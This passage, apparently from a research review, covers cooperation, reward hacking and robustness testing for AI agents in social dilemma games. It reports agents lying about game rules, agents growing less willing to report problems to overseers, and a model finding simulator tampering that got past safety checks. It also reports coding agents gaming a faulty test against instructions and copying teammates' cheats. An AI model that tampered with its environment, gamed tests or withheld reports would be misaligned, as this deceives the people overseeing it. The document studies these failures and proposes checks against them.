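In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. Their private rock-paper-scissors hands determine who values the coins more, so the players exchange messages before saying how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they are honest and always give all the coins to the player who values them more. The selfishly trained models reported their hands truthfully and then demanded every coin. Others trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat, for example by claiming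 that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted such claims.

The obvious remedy is to reward both players with the sum of their points. This produced almost perfect cooperation between copies but left the model defenceless against a greedy partner. To get cooperation that protects itself, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Leaving out discounting, the new method uses:

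own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

Suppose that β is 1 and that giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner. If the game has gone well so far and the agent's earlier advantages add up to 1, the combined advantage is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, and training encourages the generous move. If they add up to −1, the combined advantage is −3, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous only to partners who treat it well. Its reward is still its own points. The extra signal is used only in training updates, so the finished model doesn't need to see its partner's rewards.

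The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training signal | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation in exchange for protection from exploitation. When the researchers trained a new selfish agent against a fixed model trained with this method, the agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy scored higher. The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down. Agents can also use their influence over a learning partner selfishly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trained agents to steer their opponents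 towards cooperation in some games and into exploitable play in others.

A shared reward is more attractive when one owner controls the whole team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization of up to nine agents, with one collective reward and no estimate of what each agent contributed. This worked despite the old worry that a shared reward makes agents lazy. The full organization scored 39.0 per cent on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 per cent for a single agent, although much of the gain on such tasks came from using more computation.

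Good teamwork did not reliably carry over to other situations. In separate tests of collective action, cooperation varied with the incentives and with how well the agents could enforce it. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts, but in two of three scenarios, during training, they became less likely to report a problem to human overseers. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they have not tested that explanation.

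## How social metrics are gamed, and how to check for it

A researcher who selects programs for equality wants a group that shares its earnings fairly, but the search may find one in which everyone is equally poor. Similar outcomes are easy to construct for all four social metrics. Observed cases are rarer, and two results in Gallego's experiments that look like gaming are better described as ordinary failures.

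### When a measure can be gamed

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true objective with a proxy, the measure that training uses in its place. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

This means that at least one change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

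"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy ignores the kitchen but is still safe, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy while lowering the value to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

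Even the safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, on average. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if policies can mix their actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same score.

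The proof applies to scores that add up step by step, such as efficiency and peace. Equality and sustainability don't add up this way, but simple examples show that they can be hacked too.

Nearly every proxy is hackable, so calling a proxy hackable does little to establish whether a particular experiment went wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition too restrictive and argues that a good definition needs a threshold for the true objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition with such a threshold. Under that definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true objective under some reference policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy did. For experiments in this field, the unmodified system is a natural reference.

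### Four ways to raise a score

Each row of the table gives a change that raises one social metric at the group's expense. The sustainability row is an invented example, and the others use experimental results.

| Metric | Change of policy | Metric | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | In Cleanup, replace Gemini's programs from the rich-feedback runs with a program that only picks apples | 0.54 to 0.61 | Efficiency falls from 2.75 to 0.10 |
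| Sustainability | Stand still for the first 500 of 1,000 steps, then pick at the usual rate | 500 to 750 | The group eats half as many apples |
| Peace | In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest, train agents that cannot tag one another | Rises to its maximum | The apples often run out early |
| Efficiency | In Cleanup, select Gemini's programs for efficiency instead of for the lowest return | 3.16 to 3.20 | The worst-off agent's return falls from 290 to −211 |

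In the equality row, the agents become more equal mainly because they earn so little, about 10 points each instead of 275. The peace row shows the harm in giving up sanctions. Tagging and fining can lower the peace score or the total return, but they can also stop a group from stripping the orchard.

Whether the last row counts as gaming depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is the highest total return, efficiency measures it directly and the change is a small success. If the aim is also that no agent should lose by taking part, the change counts as gaming. A researcher therefore has to state the aim before looking at the results.

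### Levelling down

Philosophers call this problem with equality the levelling-down objection. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) considers the view that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, a natural disaster that leaves the better-off as poor as everyone else and helps nobody is in one way an improvement. So is blinding the sighted in a world where half the people are blind. Many find these conclusions absurd. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents levelled down in this sense when they destroyed a richer neighbour's apples without gaining any.

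The usual reply is that equality is only one aim among several. Parfit uses the term "pluralists" for people who value both equality and well-being, and he compares three outcomes. The last two columns show the results of applying the equality formula to his numbers.

| Outcome | Average | Equality | Average × equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 150 | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Half at 199, half at 200 | 199.5 | 0.999 | 199.25 |
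| Half at 101, half at 200 | 150.5 | 0.836 | 125.75 |

The first outcome ranks highest for someone who cares only about equality and lowest for someone who cares only about the total. Parfit expects most pluralists to rank it in the middle, and multiplying average by equality also puts it there.

Pluralism doesn't fully answer the objection. A pluralist can say that levelling down is wrong overall, but still has to accept that something about it is good, and critics deny even that. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that something about it is good. He argues that the objection rests on the premise that an outcome cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody, which he rejects partly because it conflicts with other principles of justice.

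A designer of training objectives can leave this dispute open, because a search responds only to the overall score. What matters is that levelling down should never raise that score, and the product meets this condition. With the original equality formula, and using the total instead of the average:

total × equality = total − (sum of gaps) / (2N)

Suppose the richest of N agents loses one apple but remains at least as rich as the others. The total falls by 1. The agent's gaps to the other N − 1 agents each shrink by 1, and the sum counts each gap twice, so the subtracted term falls by (N − 1)/N. The product therefore falls by 1/N, or 0.1 in a group of ten.

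The right-hand side also doesn't divide by the total, so it still works when agents lose points. But researchers have to calculate it for each episode before averaging, because multiplying two negative averages gives a positive score. Claude's first programs in Cleanup, for example, had an average efficiency of −1.01 and an average equality of −3.06. Multiplying these gives 3.1, about twice the 1.5 that the same calculation gives for Gemini's much better programs from the rich-feedback runs.

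Maximin neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down, because it ignores what the richer agents have.

### Perfect equality and nothing to eat

Two results in Gallego's May study look like levelling down. Under the Cleanup program mentioned earlier, every agent cleaned and none ate, which gave an equality of 1.00 and an efficiency of −2.87. The prompt optimizer GEPA produced that program with Claude Sonnet 4.6 while selecting for the lowest return. Under Gemma 4 26B's first Cleanup program, each agent lost 1,000 points, and equality was also 1.00.

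These cases are failures rather than gaming, because gaming requires a process that succeeds in raising the measure it optimizes. GEPA was optimizing to raise the lowest agent's return, but the averages for its two runs imply that the worst-off agent in the collapsed run finished at about −300, compared with an average of −151 under the unmodified system. Perfect equality was a side effect of this failure. Gemma was instructed to maximize reward per agent and also failed.

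The same programs would count as gaming if they had been selected for equality. A search for the most equal program would choose Gemma's first draft, which scored 1.00, over Gemini's best rota, which scored 0.98 and earned the agents an average of 319 points. Gemma's first program for Gathering collected no apples, and Gallego's results list its equality as 1.00 too. The formula is undefined when the total is zero, so the software presumably fills in a 1. With that convention, a search for equality could select a program in which every agent stands still.

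### Agents that learned to avoid tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) trains a tax planner to maximize equality multiplied by productivity, measured as total income. In the simulation, four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and earn income by building houses. The planner, a separate learner, sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax periods. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the agents.

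Compared with having no taxes, the planner's rates raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. The product of equality and productivity was 16 per cent higher than under the next best system, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Redistributing all income made the agents almost perfectly equal, but they produced so little that the product was much lower.

The agents learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax, while one that earns all 200 in one period pays 40 + 10 = 50. If the two rates are reversed, alternating raises the tax from 20 to 50. A later version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2021), found no such behaviour under US federal tax rates, which rise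 with income.

The agents exploited the tax rules, not the planner's objective. Equality and productivity depend on what the agents earn and keep, so the planner's score reflects the effects of tax avoidance. The planner's tax rates still gave the best results after the agents had learned to avoid taxes. Zheng and colleagues trained the planner and the agents together, because a score measured with agents that cannot adapt would mean little. The same caution applies to any social term in a reward, since agents may respond to it only after long training.

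### Altering the simulator

An agent can also raise its score by changing the game. The policy programs in Gallego's March study have access to the whole simulated world. In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five ways for a program to alter the simulator. All five got past the automatic safety checks.

The most effective cheats raised the cheating agent's reward from 17 points to about 1,000, a 59-fold increase. The increase was this large partly because the agent earned so little without cheating. When the other nine agents ran a better program, the agent earned 104 points without cheating and at most 9.6 times as much by cheating.

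Some of the alterations helped every agent, so the social metrics improved as well. In one case efficiency reached 5.99, compared with a best average of 2.75 for honest Cleanup programs in the same study. Adding more social metrics would not have exposed this, because the scores were accurate. The group did prosper, but it was no longer playing the game the researcher designed. Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

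Gallego found no tampering in the ordinary runs, in which nobody asked the models to cheat. In the May study, Gallego also checked the final systems from all twelve runs for fixed sequences of actions, access to hidden information about the simulator, and settings that suited only the test episodes, and found none.

This is only partly reassuring. If each run had a 22 per cent chance of producing a cheat, twelve clean runs would still occur about one time in 20. The inspection also covered the final systems, but not every program the models wrote along the way.

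### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's cheating can affect others when agents read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

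Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submissions, which were labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-Luna, but the effect also appeared in four other OpenAI models and two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

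An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that works, which they can still see when the cheat is rejected.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had official approval. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82 per cent if it listed the cheat as accepted. Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent in the three rounds after it first appeared, but was 12 per cent at that point when honest agents posted warnings.

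Cheating carried over to new problems mainly when agents could still see the earlier cheat. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

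Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to social metrics. But the coding agent in Gallego's May study also built on earlier work whose scores it could see. If a program gamed the score once, it would appear in the record as a success, and the agent would build later versions on it.

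### Five checks

A researcher can begin by scoring the finished policies on held-out measures, which played no part in training or selection. If the target is equality or sustainability, a useful measure is the number of apples eaten. For peace, it could be the number of apples left standing, and for efficiency, the lowest return. These measures would expose all four changes in the table of examples. Testing on new episodes as well would catch policies that suit only the training episodes. Vaid similarly advises labelling the work of agent teams as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

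A measure is no longer held out if the researcher keeps discarding policies that do badly on it. A held-out measure can also miss tampering that improves every measure at once. Comparing results with a ceiling calculated from the rules, such as the 4.8 apples per step that the Gathering map can supply, would at least reveal impossible scores.

The next check is to list each agent's return. In GEPA's collapsed run, which had a perfect equality score, the list would show ten returns close to −287. This check would also reveal cases where a few permanent cleaners had large losses, or where one agent had tampered with the game for its own benefit. It would not reveal a postponed harvest if all the agents had waited equally long.

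Reading a policy's code can explain behavior that the metrics don't. For instance, the code of Gemini's efficiency program shows that agents 0 and 1 are always assigned to clean. Reading can also catch tampering that benefits the whole group. Vaid's procedure is a good model. Software flagged suspicious code, and language models that did not know which condition it came from then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. The reading was necessary because only 78 per cent of the flags in the first experiment were correct. Researchers cannot read a neural network like this, so they have to watch recorded episodes instead.

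A read-only simulator lets a program look at the game but not change it, which prevents tampering through the simulator. Gallego lists it among the standard remedies. It has to be in place before the runs start, and it does not prevent gaming within the rules, such as postponing the harvest.

Finally, a researcher can compare runs in which the model sees a metric with runs in which it doesn't, and score both on the same held-out measures. If showing the model the equality score raises that score but makes the worst-off agent poorer, the model is probably gaming it. If the score rises and the worst-off agent also does better, the metric is more likely to be helping the agents coordinate. Of the five checks, only this one tests whether showing the metric causes the gaming.

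In Gallego's March study, showing the metrics in Cleanup raised average equality from 0.13 to 0.54 with Gemini and from −0.47 to 0.09 with Claude, and efficiency rose too. The higher totals alone would have improved the equality scores, but the gaps between agents' returns seem to have narrowed as well. The averages imply that the typical gap between two agents fell from roughly 350 to 280 points with Gemini and from 370 to 280 with Claude. This is some evidence against gaming, but there were only three runs per condition, and the paper doesn't report the individual returns.

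## Testing cooperation with new partners and in changed games

Agents can pass every check described so far and still stop cooperating when something changes. Cooperation is robust if it survives a free rider, partners from another training run, a different group size or regrowth rate, and the removal of the extra signal that helped produce it.

Good scores among copies trained together don't show any of this. Suppose the members of one group clean the river whatever happens, while the members of another clean only as long as everyone else does. When each group plays on its own, everyone cleans all the time, so both groups get the same scores for return, equality and peace. The groups differ only in how their members would react if someone stopped cleaning, which never happens. All ten agents in Gallego's experiments ran the same program, so their scores can't show how they would react either.

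### One free rider among five

In the five-player river game from the introduction, each cleaner adds ten apples to the shared harvest and gives up four. Suppose five cooperators play ten rounds, and a newcomer replaces one of them. If the newcomer never cleans, the other four produce 40 apples a round. Each player gets eight. The newcomer keeps all eight, but each cleaner is left with four after subtracting the four they gave up.

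The four cooperators could keep cleaning whatever the newcomer does, stop cleaning for one round each time the newcomer leaves the work to them, or use a beam to keep the newcomer out of the orchard and divide the apples among themselves. The table does not include the time this last option would take.

| The four cooperators | The newcomer | Return of each cooperator | Newcomer's return | Group total | Equality |
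|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | Always cleans | 60 | 60 | 300 | 1 |
| Always clean | Never cleans | 40 | 80 | 240 | 0.87 |
| Pause after free riding | Never cleans | 20 | 40 | 120 | 0.87 |
| Pause after free riding | Cleans after the first pause | 52 | 56 | 264 | 0.99 |
| Clean and shut the newcomer out | Never cleans | 60 | 0 | 240 | 0.80 |

If the four cooperate unconditionally, each of them loses 20 points because of the free rider, which gains 20 and so has no reason to change. The guilty agents described earlier could be exploited in much the same way.

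Pausing cuts the newcomer's return from free riding to 40 points, below the 60 it would get by cleaning. But if the newcomer never learns, the pauses halve everyone's return. Pausing helps only if the newcomer adapts, in which case the cooperators end up with 52 points each.

Shutting the newcomer out protects the cooperators completely, but this group scores worse on equality and peace than the one that lets itself be exploited. Both groups earn 240 points in total, but equality is 0.80 instead of 0.87, and peace is 4 instead of the maximum of 5 because one player is always out of the game. Peace and equality measure how the agents treated one another, and a group that never defends itself can score well on both.

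Shutting out one player also requires knowing who it is. Hughes and colleagues point out that the earlier artificial agents that cooperated in Cleanup learned to do so through mechanisms that don't depend on identifying individuals. Such agents could at most pause, which punishes everyone.

### How Melting Pot works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard way to test agents with unfamiliar partners. In the paper's example, a self-driving car maker doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. The cars have to work in both cases, and alongside human drivers and competitors' cars.

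The method has five steps:

1. Researchers train a population of agents in a game by any method they like, with unlimited access to the game.
2. The test designers separately create background agents with particular habits. In Cleanup, for example, some never clean and others clean only when they see enough players cleaning. The population under test never meets them in training.
3. The designers fill some places in the game from the trained population and the rest with background agents. If the trained agents are in the majority, they are "residents" receiving strangers. If they are in the minority, they are "visitors".
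4. Everyone plays without further training, and the score is the average return of the trained agents alone.
5. The designers rescale the scores so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly in the test situation.

The draw in the third step penalizes groups that depend on specialists. If two of five trained agents always clean and the other three only pick apples, four random draws with replacement will include no cleaner 13 per cent of the time.

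Leibo and colleagues also tested groups in which copies of a single trained agent fill every player slot. This test exposes an agent that did well at picking apples only because other agents cleaned. A group running one shared program plays with copies of itself from the start, so the test doesn't measure how well that group adapts to strangers.

### Prosocial agents among strangers

The 2021 paper compared selfish agents with prosocial ones, which learned from the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower. In a version of the Stag Hunt, two of the three prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as the selfish versions but scored closer to the random agent in the tests. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the prosocial agents meeting only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them later.

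Cleanup was an exception. Only prosocial agents learned to play it significantly better than random, so the selfish agents had not learned any cooperation that unfamiliar partners could disrupt. Prosocial agents also generally raised the returns of the background agents, which the main score does not count.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more than 50 games and 250 test situations. Prosocial agents again scored lower on average and again did best in Cleanup. But they now also did best in the Stag Hunt, as well as in the prisoner's dilemma and two versions of Harvest. The researchers had changed the learning algorithms and added tests in the meantime, so the Stag Hunt result seems to depend on such details. The 2021 benchmark trained each algorithm once per game, and the 2022 one did so three times.

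These algorithms are now old, but the nine Cleanup tests from 2022 remain useful because different tests require different behaviour. When three trained agents join four altruists who clean and rarely eat, they serve even the whole group best by eating the apples. When four trained agents are joined by three free riders, the four have to do all the cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that they clean at the same time, so that more apples grow than the free riders can eat before the cleaners get back.

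The rescaled score is unreliable in the free-rider test because the exploiter, which sets the upper reference point, did no better there than the random agent. A mediocre agent can therefore get a high score. Anyone using this test should also report the raw returns.

The background agents also don't learn during a test. Some of them respond to cleaning by fixed rules, so encouraging them can raise the score. But permanent free riders never change, and agents that pause their cleaning, as in the third row of the table, would only lose points. A high score in that test may come from agents that a learning partner could exploit.

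### What won the Melting Pot contest

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report on a 2023 competition built on this method. The competition used four games, including Cleanup with seven players. In the final round, agents from 23 teams played 80 episodes in each of 51 situations that the teams could not access during training. Twelve of these situations had also been used for scoring during a ten-day practice phase, when teams could still adjust their agents. Eight teams beat the best 2022 baseline.

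The winning team wrote its policies by hand. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's Cleanup agents first walk to the west wall and line up side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others become permanent apple pickers. One cleaner leaves the river if it has recently seen two other players in the water, and the other leaves if it has recently seen three. Both return to cleaning when they stop seeing apples.

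The rule for leaving the river is a sensible response to strangers, since it lets them take over the work. The line-up is a signal for recognizing teammates, and it works only with agents that run the same code, on a map with a wall in the right place. The appendix describes agents that used such a line to recognize their teammates, got a background agent to start cleaning, and then ate apples for the rest of the game. This raises the contest score, which counts only the submitted agents' returns, but few people would call it good cooperation.

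Another of the top six teams used a more general method and added a selfish player to the training games. The team reports that this improved its agents.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the top entries won by cooperating well. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how well each entry handles seven social demands, including reciprocity and following conventions, and how well it does when a demand is absent. The highest-scoring entries outperformed the others mainly when the demands were absent. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the top entries may have exploited a weakness in the contest by specializing in situations where cooperation brought little advantage.

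The evidence for deliberate specialization is weak. The model multiplies seven factors, one for each demand, and uses the same base rate for every absent demand. In a situation with one demand, the predicted score is therefore the entry's ability on that demand times the base rate to the sixth power. An entry that is good at moving around and collecting rewards will also get a high base rate. But the analysis shows that a team could win without being the best at reciprocity, which is reason enough to report results for each situation separately.

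A later contest extends this kind of testing to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) argues that most benchmarks use either fixed partners or purely competitive games, so they miss situations where both cooperation and self-interest matter.

### When the map or the rules change

Melting Pot changes the partners but keeps the map and rules the same, so testing on it can't reveal whether a policy depends on a particular wall in the map. SocialJax, whose games are mostly adapted from Melting Pot, makes it practical to vary the map and rules too. Guo and colleagues found that training in the SocialJax version of Cleanup was roughly 50 to 140 times faster than in the original.

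Their Schelling diagrams cover groups that mix cooperators with defectors, so they already provide a simple free-rider test. In the open version of Harvest, a single defector did severe damage, and the cooperators reacted by picking even less, which left more apples for the defector. In a version with two walled rooms, it took more than one defector to do similar damage, because a lone defector that had emptied one room had to find the entrance to the other before it could continue. Walls can therefore make a group look robust even if its members have no defence against free riders.

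OpenSocialJax, described earlier, varies the map, the rules and, in its mixed teams, the partners as well.

### A test plan

The following plan compares groups trained on reward alone with groups trained with an extra signal, such as a social term or a report of the social metrics. It assumes five agents in Cleanup. Neural network agents should each have a separate network, because agents that share one are copies. The researcher trains all the groups, freezes their policies and records their returns before starting the tests.

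| Test | Comparison | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replace two agents with agents from another run of the same method | The other three agents' return before and after | They keep less than 80 per cent of it |
| Replace one agent with a program that only picks apples | The newcomer's return and that of the agent it replaced | The newcomer earns more |
| Train a selfish newcomer against four frozen agents | The newcomer's cleaning and that of the agent it replaced | It learns to leave the work to the others |
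| Play with three or eight agents, or with apples growing half or twice as fast | Groups that the same method trained in the changed game | The original groups earn less than 80 per cent as much |
| Remove the extra signal | Groups that never had it | The original groups do no better |
| Have a language model write each agent's program separately | Scalar and rich feedback | Rich feedback does not raise the group's return, or an agent gains by switching to a program that only picks apples |

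The 80 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but the researcher should fix it in advance. In the free-rider test, the newcomer should replace each of the five agents in turn, because losing a cleaner may do far more damage than losing a picker. Unlike tests with fixed background agents, the test with a learning newcomer can show whether a response to free riding helps by changing the free rider's behaviour. The return from the original game is the wrong standard for the changed games, because even a perfect group will probably earn less if, for example, apples grow half as fast.

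How to remove the signal depends on where it entered. If the agents observe one another's earnings or reputations, the researcher can blank out that input. If the signal was part of the reward, the frozen agents no longer receive it, so the researcher has to continue training on each agent's own reward and see whether the cooperation lasts. If a language model used the signal to write a program, the researcher can similarly let the model revise that program several more times with only scalar feedback.

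The number of runs needed depends on how much returns vary from one training run to the next. Guo and colleagues report this variation for agents that value a partner's apple at some fraction of their own. The last column applies the earlier rule of thumb, 16 × (standard deviation / difference)², to a difference of 20 per cent between two separately trained sets of groups.

| Game and value of a partner's apple | Mean return | Standard deviation | Runs per condition |
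|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 0.25 | 1,260 | 87 | 2 |
| Cleanup, 0.5 | 1,780 | 340 | 15 |
| Cleanup, 0.75 | 1,310 | 410 | 40 |
| Cleanup, 1 (common reward) | 970 | 90 | 4 |
| Open Harvest, 1 (common reward) | 420 | 35 | 3 |

The setting with the highest return in Cleanup needs 15 runs, while most of the studies discussed here used between three and ten. The smallest run counts in the table are too low, because the rule is inaccurate for so few runs and the standard deviations are also estimates. Five runs is a sensible minimum. More episodes with the same trained group give a better estimate of how that group plays, but they can't replace more training runs.

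The first two tests need fewer runs because they measure the same groups before and after a change. The researcher can calculate the change in each group, then replace the 16 in the formula with 8 and use the standard deviation of the changes instead of the returns. A method should pass a test with an 80 per cent threshold only if its entire 95 per cent confidence interval lies above that threshold. A drop may fail to reach statistical significance only because there were too few runs. With six tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four if the tests are independent, so the researcher should name the most important test beforehand.

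The test with separate programs could go as follows:

1. In five separate conversations, a language model writes a program for one agent each. The instruction is to maximize that agent's own return, and no conversation includes the other agents' code.
2. The five programs play together for several episodes.
3. Each conversation receives its own agent's return. In the rich version, it also receives the four social metrics for the group.
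4. The model revises each program three times in this way.
5. The researcher replaces one final program at a time with a simple apple picker and records whether that agent earns more.

Each group of five programs counts as one run, because the programs develop in response to one another. Nobody has yet measured how much the results of this procedure vary, so the experiment should start with five pilot runs per condition. If the results vary about as much as those for Gallego's shared programs, where the earlier estimate for Gemini was about 11 runs per condition, the experiment would need 22 groups and 110 separate conversations.

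Rich feedback could also reduce cooperation here, because a model given metrics showing that the group is doing well might program its own agent to stop cleaning. Five programs by the same model may again be almost copies of each other. A harder test would have a different model write each program, then add a program from a model that took no part in the earlier rounds.
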